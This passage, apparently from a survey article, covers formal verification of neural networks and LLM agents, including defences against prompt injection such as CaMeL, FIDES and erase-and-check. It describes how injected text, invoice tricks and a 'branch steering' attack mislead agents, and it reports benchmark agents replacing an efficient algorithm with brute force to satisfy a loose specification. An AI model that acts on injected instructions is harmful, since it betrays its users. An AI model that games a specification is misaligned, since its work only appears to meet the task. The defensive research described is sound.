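Later tools handled much larger networks. Kouvaros reports that VENUS, a tool from Imperial College London, went from networks of a few thousand units to networks of millions in four years, including systems that Boeing developed to detect objects and assist with landing. Researchers most often check whether such a network's output stays the same when a given image changes slightly. This question is narrower than the one about ACAS Xu, and it leaves far fewer units undecided than a question about all possible images. Kouvaros still considers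 scale the main difficulty, especially once a proof has to cover an agent acting in its environment.

### Following an agent over time

Akintunde and colleagues tried their 2018 method on a small network meant to hold a simulated pendulum upright. They asked whether a pendulum leaning left and moving left could pick up speed to the left after the network had acted. The solver found a case in which it could, but proved that the same could not happen on the right. The network had therefore learned to treat the two sides differently, which a few tests could easily have missed.

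Questions about a single step took about 50 milliseconds each to answer. Each extra step added only 246 yes-or-no variables, but questions about eight steps took between 77 and 150 seconds. At the simulator's 20 steps per second, eight steps cover 0.4 seconds of motion.

The proof also depended on approximations, because a pendulum's motion involves sines, which linear inequalities cannot express exactly. The researchers trained other neural networks to approximate the sine curves. The result holds for these approximations, whose errors matter more as the number of steps grows. This is a mild form of the environment problem, because the physics of a pendulum is known, while there are no known equations for what a customer will type next.

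The 2018 environment was also deterministic, so the same action in the same state always had the same result. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) allowed several possible results, so a proof has to cover every possible run. If each step has three possible results, ten steps give 59,049 possible runs.

One test case was a character crossing a frozen lake, represented as a grid of nine squares with two holes. Because the ice is slippery, the character may slip to either side of the chosen direction. The program proved that a network with two layers of 32 units would keep the character out of the holes for at least ten steps, however it slipped. It also showed that the network could not guarantee reaching the goal in any fixed number of steps up to ten. Safety and usefulness therefore need separate specifications.

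Their other test was an aircraft system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The aircraft began about 130 feet above another and descended towards it. The specification required them to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically. At the slowest descent rate tested, the program proved that the aircraft met this requirement for ten seconds. At the next rate, it found a run in which the pilot followed the advice but the gap still shrank to under 98 feet after three seconds. To limit the number of branches, the researchers gave the pilot only three possible accelerations at each step. The proof does not cover the values in between, which a real pilot could choose.

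### Agents with memory

All these agents responded only to the current state. An LLM agent also responds to what happened earlier, because its input includes the whole conversation. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) studied agents with a simpler kind of memory, using recurrent networks that store some numbers at each step and read them at the next. The specifications could be any formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), including ones with no time limit, such as "the pole always stays balanced".

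Rough bounds get worse in a network with memory because errors accumulate from step to step. In an example from the paper, a small recurrent network adds the difference between two quantities to its stored value at each step. The difference is never positive, so the stored value stays at 0. Interval bounds leave out the connection between the quantities and allow an increase of up to 1 per step. After three steps they give a range of 0 to 3, which is too wide to prove that the value stays below 2. The exact method proves this by splitting the problem into cases.

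Hosseini and colleagues combine the two approaches. A fast program computes bounds and returns either "true" or "unknown". If the result is "unknown", a slower, exact program uses the bounds to rule out cases. For a simulated lunar lander with two recurrent layers of 32 units, checks covering ten steps took between 6.6 and 9.2 minutes. An earlier method ran out of time after five steps.

For specifications without a time limit, the program looks for an inductive invariant, like the range from 0 to 1 in the cart example. It proved that one network, with two layers of 16 units, would keep a pole balanced on a moving cart indefinitely. Each of the four checks on this network took less than 12 seconds, but for a network with a single layer of 32 units, two of the four ran past the limit of 10,000 seconds. How hard a network is to verify depends on what it has learned as well as on its size, and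 nobody can tell in advance which networks will be easy.

Between 2017 and 2025, researchers moved from questions about a single output to questions about unlimited time, memory and uncertain surroundings. The agents' networks did not become correspondingly larger. An agent with two layers of 32 units is smaller than one of the aircraft networks from 2017.

### An unknown number of agents

Other work deals with systems of many agents. A proof about three robots does not cover four, and a designer may not know how many will take part. Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024), in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, found a way to prove a property for every possible number of agents at once, provided that the agents are identical and the specification covers a fixed number of steps.

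The method keeps a few agents as they are and replaces all the others with one abstract agent, which records which states the others occupy but not how many are in each. This works because agents in these systems can see which actions were taken, but not who took them or how many did. If a rule about every possible run holds for both the abstract system and the system with only the few original agents, it holds for any larger number of agents.

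The researchers tested the method on a game in which a colony needs a guard. Each agent starts with three health points. An agent loses two points by guarding and gains one by resting, but if nobody guards, everyone loses three. In a colony of two, each agent can guard once, which leaves both with two points, but guarding again would kill either of them. The program confirmed that two agents cannot both survive three rounds. It also proved that in any colony of three or more, some sequence of choices keeps two agents alive for the three to five rounds tested. It could not prove that two agents survive in every run, because all the agents might choose to rest.

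The network in this experiment had two hidden layers of four units each. The conditions also differ greatly from those of LLM agents, which often have different instructions and exchange free-text messages. A buying agent, for example, has to know what the seller wrote, but the abstraction keeps only the set of actions that at least one agent took. The result shows that proofs for an unlimited number of agents are possible when the agents interact simply enough.

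### Transformers

Language models use a different design, the transformer, which represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Its attention layers mix information from all the words in a text. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so its graph is curved, and splitting it at corners no longer gives an exact answer.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first method for verifying transformers. It replaces each curve with straight lines above and below it. This can work better than intervals, as the cart example shows. The controller's output u never rises above the line 0.5 − 0.5x, so x + u is at most 0.5 + 0.5x, which is at most 1. The line proves the property without splitting because it keeps some of the connection between x and u. For a product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one such upper line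 is the first number. However, every line leaves a gap, and the gaps add up from layer to layer.

Shi and colleagues verified networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. The specification was that the classification must not change when the embedding of one or two words moves by up to a certain distance. They compared the distance they could prove safe with the distance to the nearest real word that changed the classification. On Yelp reviews, using straight-line distance, the proven distance averaged 48% of the distance to that word for a one-layer network and 7% for a three-layer network. The three-layer network was probably almost as robust as the one-layer network, but the method could prove much less of its robustness.

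The three layers contain about 1.6 million weights, not counting the embeddings. Shi and colleagues did not attempt BERT, whose smaller version has 110 million parameters, because the available methods could not give tight bounds for it. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) later tightened the bounds for the step that turns attention scores into proportions, which made it possible to verify more cases. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) looks for the largest distance within which a given text keeps its classification. It still considers only encoders, the type of transformer used to classify text. The models in LLM agents generate text, and each word becomes input for the next, so a proof about one tool call may have to cover hundreds of such steps.

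Apart from size, another problem is that these proofs guarantee that an answer stays the same after a small change, which is useful only when it should stay the same. If a customer changes "$40" to "$400", the agent should respond differently, even if the two embeddings are very close. The guarantee also doesn't cover prompt injections, because an attacker adds whole sentences instead of changing one or two words. For an LLM agent, the hard part would be specifying which changes to a text should not affect its actions.

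### Statistical certificates

A statistical certificate gives an upper limit on a model's failure rate over a defined distribution of prompts, rather than a guarantee for every input. Researchers draw a random sample from the distribution, run the model on it and calculate the limit. The arithmetic is the same as for testing. If 3,000 independent prompts produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

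The calculation behind a statistical certificate uses only the model's answers, so it works for a model of any size that can be run, even one that outsiders can reach only through a paid service. Model size does limit proofs about every small change to an input, because they have to deal with each layer of the network. Shi and colleagues' proofs had already become weak at three layers.

In return, the guarantee is much weaker. The certificate bounds the average failure rate on one distribution, the D in Wing's notation, but guarantees nothing about any particular prompt. Random sampling will almost certainly miss a very rare prompt ending that makes a model ignore its instructions, so even a correct certificate offers no protection from an attacker who finds one.

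The guarantee weakens further when an agent takes many steps. If each step fails at most 0.1% of the time, a run of 50 steps could fail up to 5% of the time. The 0.1% must also be measured in situations the agent actually encounters, and an early mistake can lead to situations that were rare in the sample. Sampling whole runs is safer, although each run takes more compute than a single prompt.

Some methods give a stronger guarantee by changing the system around the model. In randomised smoothing, a program makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each and takes a majority vote over the model's answers. If the majority is large enough, no small change to the original input can change the result. This guarantee holds with a stated level of confidence, because the program estimates the vote from a sample. It applies to the voting system and not to the model alone, and voting is easier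 for a yes-or-no verdict than for a long answer.

Erase-and-check guarantees that text added to the end of a harmful request, up to a set limit such as 20 words, cannot hide the request from a safety filter that would catch it without the addition. The filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last word, then without its last two, and so on up to the limit. If an attacker has added no more than 20 words, one of these versions is the original request. The method rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. The guarantee holds for any language model behind the filter. It doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter misses even without added text, and checking more versions increases the chance of rejecting a harmless prompt.

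### What no checker can decide

Most of the exact proofs above cover a fixed number of steps. Without that limit, no algorithm can always answer certain questions, even about tiny systems. Akintunde and colleagues proved this in 2021 by building a Turing machine out of an agent and its environment. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and it reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. They stored the part of the tape to the left of the machine as the digits of a decimal number, with the nearest symbol first.

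Suppose this number is 0.21. To write a 1 and move right, the system adds 1 and divides by ten, which gives 0.121. To move back, it multiplies by ten and removes the whole-number part, which restores 0.21. A handful of ReLUs can carry out these operations. Asking whether the system ever reaches a given state then amounts to asking whether a program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer the second question correctly for every program, so none can answer the first for every such system. The construction needs numbers with unlimited digits, which no physical computer can store.

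LLM agents run into the same limit more directly, because an agent with a shell can run any program. The following argument shows that no checker can decide for every agent whether it ever pays without confirmation:

1. Suppose such a checker exists, and that it always finishes with a correct "yes" or "no".
2. Take any program P that only calculates and cannot make payments.
3. Build an agent that runs P until it stops and then pays without asking.
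4. This agent breaks the payment rule if P stops, and obeys it if P runs forever.
5. The checker's verdict on the agent would therefore reveal whether P stops, which no algorithm can do for every program.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the argument. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. "Never leaks a password" and "never deletes a customer's file" are both such properties.

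The theorem applies only to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a search through all of them would eventually end. But a single gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, which is again too many for any search to get through.

The theorem rules out a checker that handles every agent, always finishes, never makes a mistake and always answers "yes" or "no". A checker that may also answer "unknown" can have the other three qualities. For example, a checker that approves every agent that has no access to a payment function, and answers "unknown" for the rest, never makes a mistake and finishes immediately. Hosseini and colleagues' fast program works on the same principle. The theorem does not establish how often a good checker must answer "unknown".

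Developers can also change the agent so that a checker doesn't need to find out whether P ever stops. If the scaffold blocks unconfirmed payments, as in the earlier model-checking example, the agent in step 3 cannot break the rule whether or not P stops, so the checker can approve it.

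## Proofs about the plans, permissions and code around the model

A scaffold that keeps the payment function locked until it has logged a confirmation prevents unconfirmed payments whatever the model requests. Since 2025, researchers have extended this idea well beyond payments. They prove properties of the program that sits between the model and the outside world, assuming that the model may output any text. The goal changes from proving that one model M satisfies a property P (M ⊨ P) to proving that the agent S(M), which is M inside the scaffold S, satisfies P for every M (S(M) ⊨ P).

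The model's billions of parameters then don't make the proof any harder, and a developer can switch to a newer model without redoing it. "Every M" also includes a model that an attacker controls completely through a prompt injection. But such a proof can only rule actions out. It has to hold even for a model that outputs nonsense, so it can't guarantee that a customer like Rossi ever gets a thermostat.

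### Checking a workflow before it runs

Many developers restrict the model's choice of tools by using a framework such as LangGraph or CrewAI to lay out the work as a graph, with a node for each step (a model call, a tool call, a human approval) and an arrow for each permitted move. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that extracts this graph from code written in any of four frameworks and analyses it before the agent runs.

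The motivating example is an agent that sorts and answers email. A developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority messages but forgets to connect it to the sending step, so those messages silently go unanswered. A runtime monitor can't catch this until such a message arrives. A search of the graph finds the step with no exit and prints the path that leads to it. Other checks look for exits that no path reaches and for loops that never lead to an exit.

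The basic check for human approval passes if the graph contains an approval step anywhere, even on a path unrelated to payments. A stricter, optional version deletes every approval step and then searches the graph from the start. If the search still reaches the payment tool, some route to it bypasses human approval.

For rules about order, Agentproof combines the graph with a small automaton, a machine that remembers only as much of the past as the rule needs. The automaton for the payment rule has three states: "waiting", "confirmed" and "broken". The program then searches pairs of a graph node and an automaton state. Suppose a developer has added a shortcut for regular customers:

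1. The search starts at (look up order, waiting) and moves to (state amount, waiting).
2. One arrow leads to (customer confirms, confirmed) and then to (pay, confirmed), which is allowed.
3. The shortcut leads from "state amount" straight to (pay, broken), and the path to that pair is the counterexample.

With 5,000 nodes and three states, there are at most 15,000 node-state pairs to visit, and Agentproof handled graphs of that size in under a second. Agentproof avoids state-space explosion because the graph leaves out amounts, customers and everything anyone writes.

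Xavier and colleagues tried the program on 18 workflows they had built themselves. It found that 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule requiring human approval. The researchers warn that these rates show what the program can detect, not how common such faults are in real products.

The method is of little use when the graph has little structure. Rossi's agent would appear as one model node with arrows to every tool and back, so the search would find that any tool can follow any other. The result also depends on an accurate graph. For LangGraph, the program partly relies on names to recognise approval steps, so a step called "human review" that involves no human might pass. If the framework adds agents during a run, someone has to check the new graph. Xavier and colleagues leave prompt injection out of scope. In a fixed graph, injected text can't remove an approval step that every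 path must pass through, but it can still mislead the person who approves.

### Asking a solver what the permissions allow

Permissions are another part of the scaffold that exists before the run. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the outside. A supervisor outside the agent's environment checks outgoing requests against a policy, and can allow the agent to read from a service while blocking it from writing to it. The supervisor also keeps real passwords out of the sandbox and inserts them into a request only after the request has passed the check.

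Rules in such a policy that look harmless individually may be harmful in combination. A guide to the tool, *Policy Prover*, mentions a read-only folder that another setting makes writable, and a list of allowed addresses that a wildcard makes too broad. The prover translates the whole policy into logical conditions and passes them to Z3, a solver that looks for values that satisfy them all. The prover checks whether data can leave the sandbox, and whether the agent can write where the policy was meant to allow only reading.

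Here is a small version of the second question. A policy for a code-hosting site has two rules:

- Rule 1: the program is the web client, and the action is "read".
- Rule 2: the program is Git, the standard tool for copying and uploading code.

A request goes through if either rule matches, so the query is (Rule 1 or Rule 2) and action = write. Rule 1 can't satisfy it, because the action would have to be both "read" and "write". Rule 2 doesn't restrict the action, so the solver returns a solution: program = Git, action = write. The agent can therefore upload code, although the developer may have meant Rule 2 to allow only downloads. If the developer adds "and the action is read" to Rule 2, the query has no solution. This means the policy blocks every write request it can describe, including those nobody thought to test.

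A solver can also compare two versions of a rule. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) uses a policy that opens ports 80 and 443, the standard web ports, on production servers only. An agent asked to shorten the rule might write `is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`. Because "and" (`&&`) applies before "or" (`||`), the new rule opens port 443 on every server. A solver searching for a case where the two versions disagree finds port 443 on a server that is not in production. A test suite that tried only production servers would pass both versions.

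These checks help with specification as well as test coverage, because they show a developer what a policy actually permits. They don't show whether a permitted action is a good one. For example, an agent that answers customers needs permission to send email, and that permission also allows it to send one customer's address to another.

### Tracking where data came from

Proving that an agent withstands prompt injection requires a definition of withstanding it. Computer security has had a suitable one, noninterference, since 1982. It requires that the agent take the same actions in any two runs that differ only in their untrusted text. Taken literally, this is too strict for most useful work, because an agent told to pay an untrusted invoice has to take the amount from it. The 2025 designs therefore specify which parts of an action may depend on untrusted text.

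The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a suggestion by Willison from 2023 to divide the work between two language models. Suppose a user writes, "Pay the invoice that Acme sent today":

1. The first model sees the user's request but none of the email. It writes a short program: find the email, extract the amount and the account number, and pay.
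2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs this program. When a step requires reading the email, the interpreter passes the text to a second model that has no tools and can only return values, such as a number.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may see it. Anything computed from a labelled value inherits the label.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels. It might require that account numbers come from the user or from the company's list of suppliers. If they don't, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user.

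Hidden words in the invoice can't add a step, because the first model finished writing the program before anyone opened the email. They can still make the second model return a different account number, which the labels are meant to detect.

AgentDojo is a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under these guarantees, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without a defence. That is a modest drop for a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognising attacks. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process and developers pay for).

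*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that keeps the ordinary agent loop. Each piece of data has one label for whether its source is trusted and one for who may see it, and when two pieces are combined, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. One untrusted email would therefore make the whole conversation untrusted, after which the policy may forbid payments. To prevent this, the scaffold can store the email in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. If the model needs to know something about the contents, it can ask a separate model whose answer is restricted to, say, yes or no. An attacker can make that answer wrong but can't put an instruction in it.

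Both designs have weaknesses. In *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), Tallam and Miller object that CaMeL trusts whatever the user types, even though users paste in text from elsewhere. They and CaMeL's designers also discuss side channels, through which information escapes without appearing in any tool call's arguments. If a program looks up a clinic only when a test result is positive, anyone who can see the look-up learns the result. Somebody also has to write the policies, and users who are often asked for approval may stop reading the requests.

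Planning in advance is hard for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because it usually has to look before it can decide what to click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach to such agents by having the first model write a plan with branches for the situations it can foresee. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard set of computer tasks. The design guarantees that injected instructions cannot add steps to the plan, but the researchers described a new attack, branch steering, that succeeds even when this guarantee holds. The attacker changes what appears on the screen so that the agent follows a branch that is in the plan but wrong for the situation.

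In these papers, "provable" refers to the design, so an error in the interpreter's code could still let an unlabelled value through. *PerMIT* (2026) provides proofs, checked with the proof checker Lean, for an agent's long-term memory, where text that an attacker plants today may influence an action next week. The proofs hold for arbitrary agent strategies (the "every M" of this approach). One theorem shows that, under stated conditions, two runs with independently chosen attacks produce the same outgoing actions, replies and protected memory. This is noninterference for a working program with one user. The proofs don't cover the mechanism for sharing judgements about what to trust among many users, or the limits on how often users have to confirm something. Writing the proofs in Lean also exposed errors in the specification, which the researchers corrected.

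### Proving a policy written as code

CaMeL's policies are short programs that someone has to write. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write such policies and then checks them by proof. A user describes a security rule in plain language. The model is prompted once to write a policy function, Python code that returns a verdict on a proposed action, and again to write the conditions the function must meet. The system then tests the function and passes it to Nagini, a program that proves properties of Python code. If the proof fails, the system sends the error back to the language model, which tries again.

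Nagini proves a statement called a Hoare triple, written {C₁} p {C₂}: if condition C₁ holds when the program p starts, then C₂ holds when it ends. One of the paper's test sets has an agent answer questions about intensive-care records, with each role restricted to certain databases. A suitable triple would be:

- C₁: `role` and `database` are valid names.
- p: the function `allow(role, database)`.
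- C₂: if the answer is "yes", the database is on the list for that role.

The proof is done once, before the agent runs. During the run, the scaffold only has to call the function, which is fast. If the function returns "no", the system can end the task, block the action, withhold the tool's result, or tell the agent which rule it broke and ask for a new plan.

The proof does not cover how `role` gets its value. In the experiments, a language model read the agent's data and filled in the function's arguments. If a visitor writes "I am the physician on duty" and the model fills in "physician", the function returns "yes" for the wrong person, even though the triple still holds. A developer could avoid this by taking the role from the login system, but an argument such as "the customer has agreed" has no such source.

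A language model also writes the conditions, so the proof checks two machine-written readings of the same request against each other. VeriGuard asks the user about ambiguities, but when no user is available, another component chooses the most plausible interpretation. If both readings contain the same misunderstanding, the proof still succeeds. The next section covers experiments on how often translations from plain language go wrong.

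### Guaranteed safe AI

All these methods describe safety in terms of the agent's requests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) aims to describe it in terms of effects on the world, using the world model, safety specification and verifier mentioned earlier. Its many co-authors include Seshia, Wing and Barrett, the last of whom also worked on Reluplex.

The world model has to include a measure of its own uncertainty, so the guarantee may be a probability, such as an upper limit on the chance that a plan causes a blackout. For each component, the paper ranks the ways of supplying it from weak to strong. A world model near the weak end may be a network that nobody can inspect, while a stronger one consists of equations that people can read and criticise.

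A specification such as "the plan must not make anyone ill" refers to events outside the computer, so proving that a plan satisfies it requires a model of every way the agent's output could make someone ill.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that sufficiently accurate models of the physical world won't exist for the most important dangers. A proof about a physical system is only as reliable as the description of that system. Many of the feared harms involve biology or human psychology, which nobody can model in enough detail. Predicting what a new DNA sequence would do in a human body, for instance, would require a model of the body. Even a good model would need accurate measurements of the current state of the world. Dickson also doubts that AI can close these gaps in time, because a system able to do so would already be powerful enough to be dangerous.

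Defenders replied that the guarantee was always relative to a world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Ammann, who co-wrote the original paper, makes this argument. Engineers rely on models of bridges and aircraft without claiming that they match the world exactly. A model can also be deliberately pessimistic. For example, verifying a laboratory machine that makes only DNA sequences from an approved list doesn't require a simulation of the human body, though someone has to justify the list. While the system runs, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler, safer controller when they diverge, much as Seshia and colleagues had recommended for cars.

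The two sides differ mainly on how much useful work fits inside such restrictions. The reply is convincing for an electricity grid, whose physics engineers already model. Dickson's objection stands for an assistant that gives people advice, because no list of approved sentences would be both safe and useful. The doubt about AI's help is now weaker for proofs, since by late 2026 language models were writing more of them than any group of experts could. But the models have not removed the need for a world model or for measurements of the world.

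The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) turned the proposal into a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The plan had three parts: a mathematical language and software tools for world models and specifications, AI systems trained to use them, and tests in areas such as electricity grids and clinical trials. The programme aimed to produce a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another system's plan through only if it came with a proof. Around the end of 2025, the programme shifted its emphasis from training its own AI systems to building the tools, because general-purpose models had advanced faster than the plan assumed. Dickson's objections are weakest in the areas chosen for the tests, which have well-understood rules and good measurements.

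### AI makes proofs cheap

Until recently, proofs about real software took too much expert time for most projects. The standard example is seL4, a kernel (the innermost part of an operating system) with about 8,700 lines of code, which took experts years to verify. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the company and its partner Theorem had used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

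The method starts from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz service looks for crashes by feeding random data to open-source programs. Each library comes with small test programs, called harnesses, that pass the data to its functions. A harness implies the specification that no input should make it fail, and Claude's task was to prove this for every input. The proofs cover 239 harnesses and inputs under 64 megabytes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. Because fuzzing tests only a sample of possible inputs, these proofs are the most direct answer so far to the problem of test coverage.

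The attempts to prove correctness also uncovered hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed, and the proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proof checker Rocq confirms those lines, so nobody has to read them.

People do have to read what the theorems state. *Pre-QED* (2026) observes that each proof covers exactly the calls its harness makes, and another program may use the same library differently. Test authors wrote the harnesses to find crashes, and *Pre-QED* expresses doubt that they describe a library's environment well. If a harness compresses data, decompresses it and compares the result with the original, the proof establishes both that the code doesn't crash and that no data is lost. If a harness only calls a calculator's functions and discards the answers,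 the proof would establish that the calculator doesn't crash, but not that it adds correctly.

The proofs also depend on the processor. Anthropic's proofs apply to programs for RISC-V, a processor design with a simple instruction set, but most people run these libraries on other processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof for the more common x86 design. One routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version. The x86 proof follows a program from launch to exit, but it assumes a particular processor and no outside interference, and it allows for a crash in the start-up code. The environment problem arises here too, although engineers can at least write the assumptions down.

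Google DeepMind chose a harder kind of property to prove. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, describe how AI agents wrote over three million lines of Lean proof about the encryption in the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. Code that never crashes can still leak secrets, so the researchers had to state what the encryption should guarantee. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a press report that the work took four weeks and found no new flaws. When the agents examined old versions with known flaws, the proofs failed, as they should. This was a valuable check, because a specification loose enough to accept the broken versions would have been of little use.

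The result covers less than the phrase "Signal is verified" suggests. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the researchers analysed a small test program for two-person conversations. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the phone apps, side channels and key generation among the parts left out. For this reason, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties proved and the parts taken on trust instead of speaking of "formally verified software". Peer review used to give some protection against trivial theorems, but reviewers can't keep up with the volume that AI now produces.

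Proving code correct has become cheap enough for ordinary projects. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates the cost at a few dollars per line of code for cryptographic programs written in Rust, with large variations. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof by AI agents about xv6, a small teaching kernel. The proof takes about 1.6 million lines to cover 6,657 lines of code, or roughly 240 lines of proof per line of code. The work exposed 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the mathematical model of the processor, which such a proof assumes is correct.

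Agents that write both the program and the proof can also choose a program that is much easier to prove correct but far slower. In one task from *Vero* (2026), the reference program used the Hungarian algorithm, an efficient way to match items, such as workers to jobs, at the lowest total cost. Several agents replaced it with a program that tries every possible matching. With 20 workers, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ matchings to try. The proof checker would not reject this program, because the specification required a correct answer but set no limit on running time.

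### Proofs about the agent's own software

The scaffold is ordinary code, so the same methods should apply to it. In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, reported asking Claude to describe the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building scaffolds, in Lean and other formal languages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes, some for race conditions, where the result depends on which of two events happens first.

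Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real but argue that such an exercise does not show that the code is correct. Claude read the program and wrote its own description, and the proofs are about that description. If it omits an error path, the proofs will not reveal the omission. In a benchmark the paper cites, formal descriptions by leading models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only around 46% for agreement with the real code. Claude's description of one well-known program largely reproduced a published design that differed from what the program did.

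The two established remedies are to derive the description from the code by fixed translation rules, or to prove things about the compiled program directly, as Anthropic and DeepMind did. An easier check is to run the description and the program on the same random inputs and compare the results. This catches some errors but doesn't prove that the two agree. Bug-finding needs none of these methods, because a developer can confirm each bug in the code itself.

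A proof of the payment lock's code is now affordable. At a few dollars a line, 2,000 lines would cost several thousand dollars if they were no harder to prove than the cryptographic programs. The lock also depends on the operating system to keep the agent from changing the log of confirmations or reading the payment password from another program's memory. The xv6 proof does not yet show that one program's data stays hidden from another. A developer would have to list every service the agent can reach, to rule out any other way of moving money. If a language model decides whether "fine, I suppose" counts as a confirmation, the lock opens whenever the model classifies a reply as one.

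## Experiments on turning written rules into formal specifications

The proofs in the previous section all require someone to first translate the rule from ordinary language into a formal statement. As the email-only rule in Rossi's case showed, a proof cannot reveal that the rule itself is wrong. Most runtime monitors have the same weakness, because they compare each action with the translated rule, not the original sentence.

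In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that rechecks a list of written conditions just before an agent changes a database. In 3,520 trials covered by those conditions, it allowed no unsafe changes. The researchers then tried five hazards that the conditions left out, and the monitor stopped none of them.

Language models now do much of the translating. In a typical experiment, a model receives a sentence and writes a formula or a planning problem. A program first checks the grammar of the output, then compares its meaning with that of a reference answer. It compares meaning rather than text because people can write the same rule in many ways. For formulas, the program checks whether the model's formula and the reference accept exactly the same runs.

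### A grammatical formula with the wrong meaning

Take the rule "authenticate the customer before reading the record". A careless translator might notice that it mentions two events and write:

**F** authenticate ∧ **F** read

This means "authenticate at some point, and read at some point". The grammar is fine, but the formula ignores the order. A correct version is:

(**F** read) → (¬read **U** authenticate)

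The arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not", so the formula requires that if a read ever happens, no read happens until authentication. It has the same meaning as the "weak until" form of the payment rule, with other events filled in. The two formulas give different verdicts on short traces:

| Trace | Wrong formula | Right formula |
|---|---|---|
| authenticate, read | accepts | accepts |
| read, authenticate | accepts | rejects |
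| authenticate, end the call | rejects | accepts |
| state the opening hours, end the call | rejects | accepts |

The second trace contains a read, so the right formula requires an authentication with no read before it. The read comes first, so the formula rejects the trace. The last two traces contain no read, so the "if" part is false and the rule holds. The wrong formula accepts the one real violation and rejects the trace in which a customer only wanted the opening hours. Both formulas give the same result on the first trace, so a developer who tried only that one would see no difference.

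Even the correct formula covers only what the sentence mentions, so an agent could authenticate Ann and then read Bob's record without violating it. The payment rule had a similar gap, since it didn't cover the amount.

### Planning problems

The best-known measurements of this gap use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes tasks for a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. A domain file lists the possible actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on writing the problem file from the domain file and an English description. Its 145,918 descriptions cover three textbook domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

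In one task, a model must write a problem file for turning each of two towers of blocks upside down. The model could wrongly write a goal that leaves the blocks where they are, and the file would still be grammatical and a planner could solve it by doing nothing. Zuo and colleagues therefore wrote a program that turns the model's file and a reference file into graphs of objects and facts. The program adds any facts that must be true whenever the goal is reached, then tries to pair up the objects so that the graphs match. They proved that this check passes exactly when the two files describe the same problem.

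OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote grammatical files 96.1% of the time and solvable ones 94.4% of the time, but only 24.8% of its files were correct. Google's Gemma 2 27B had the highest accuracy, 34.2%, after extra training on examples. Some of the errors occurred because the models kept declaring object types that the supplied domains did not use, and accuracy rose considerably when the scoring ignored this.

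Dantas and colleagues cite these figures when they call specification the bottleneck for safe agents, but the figures are now out of date. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems each. GPT-5.5 got 93.2% right at the first attempt and Claude Opus 4.7 got 96.7%. With one worked example and up to two rounds of repair, they reached 98.3% and 100% respectively. On these tasks, the old gap between writing grammatically valid specifications and writing ones with the right meaning has nearly closed. The sample is small, though, and even 60 successes out of 60 are compatible with an error rate of almost 5%.

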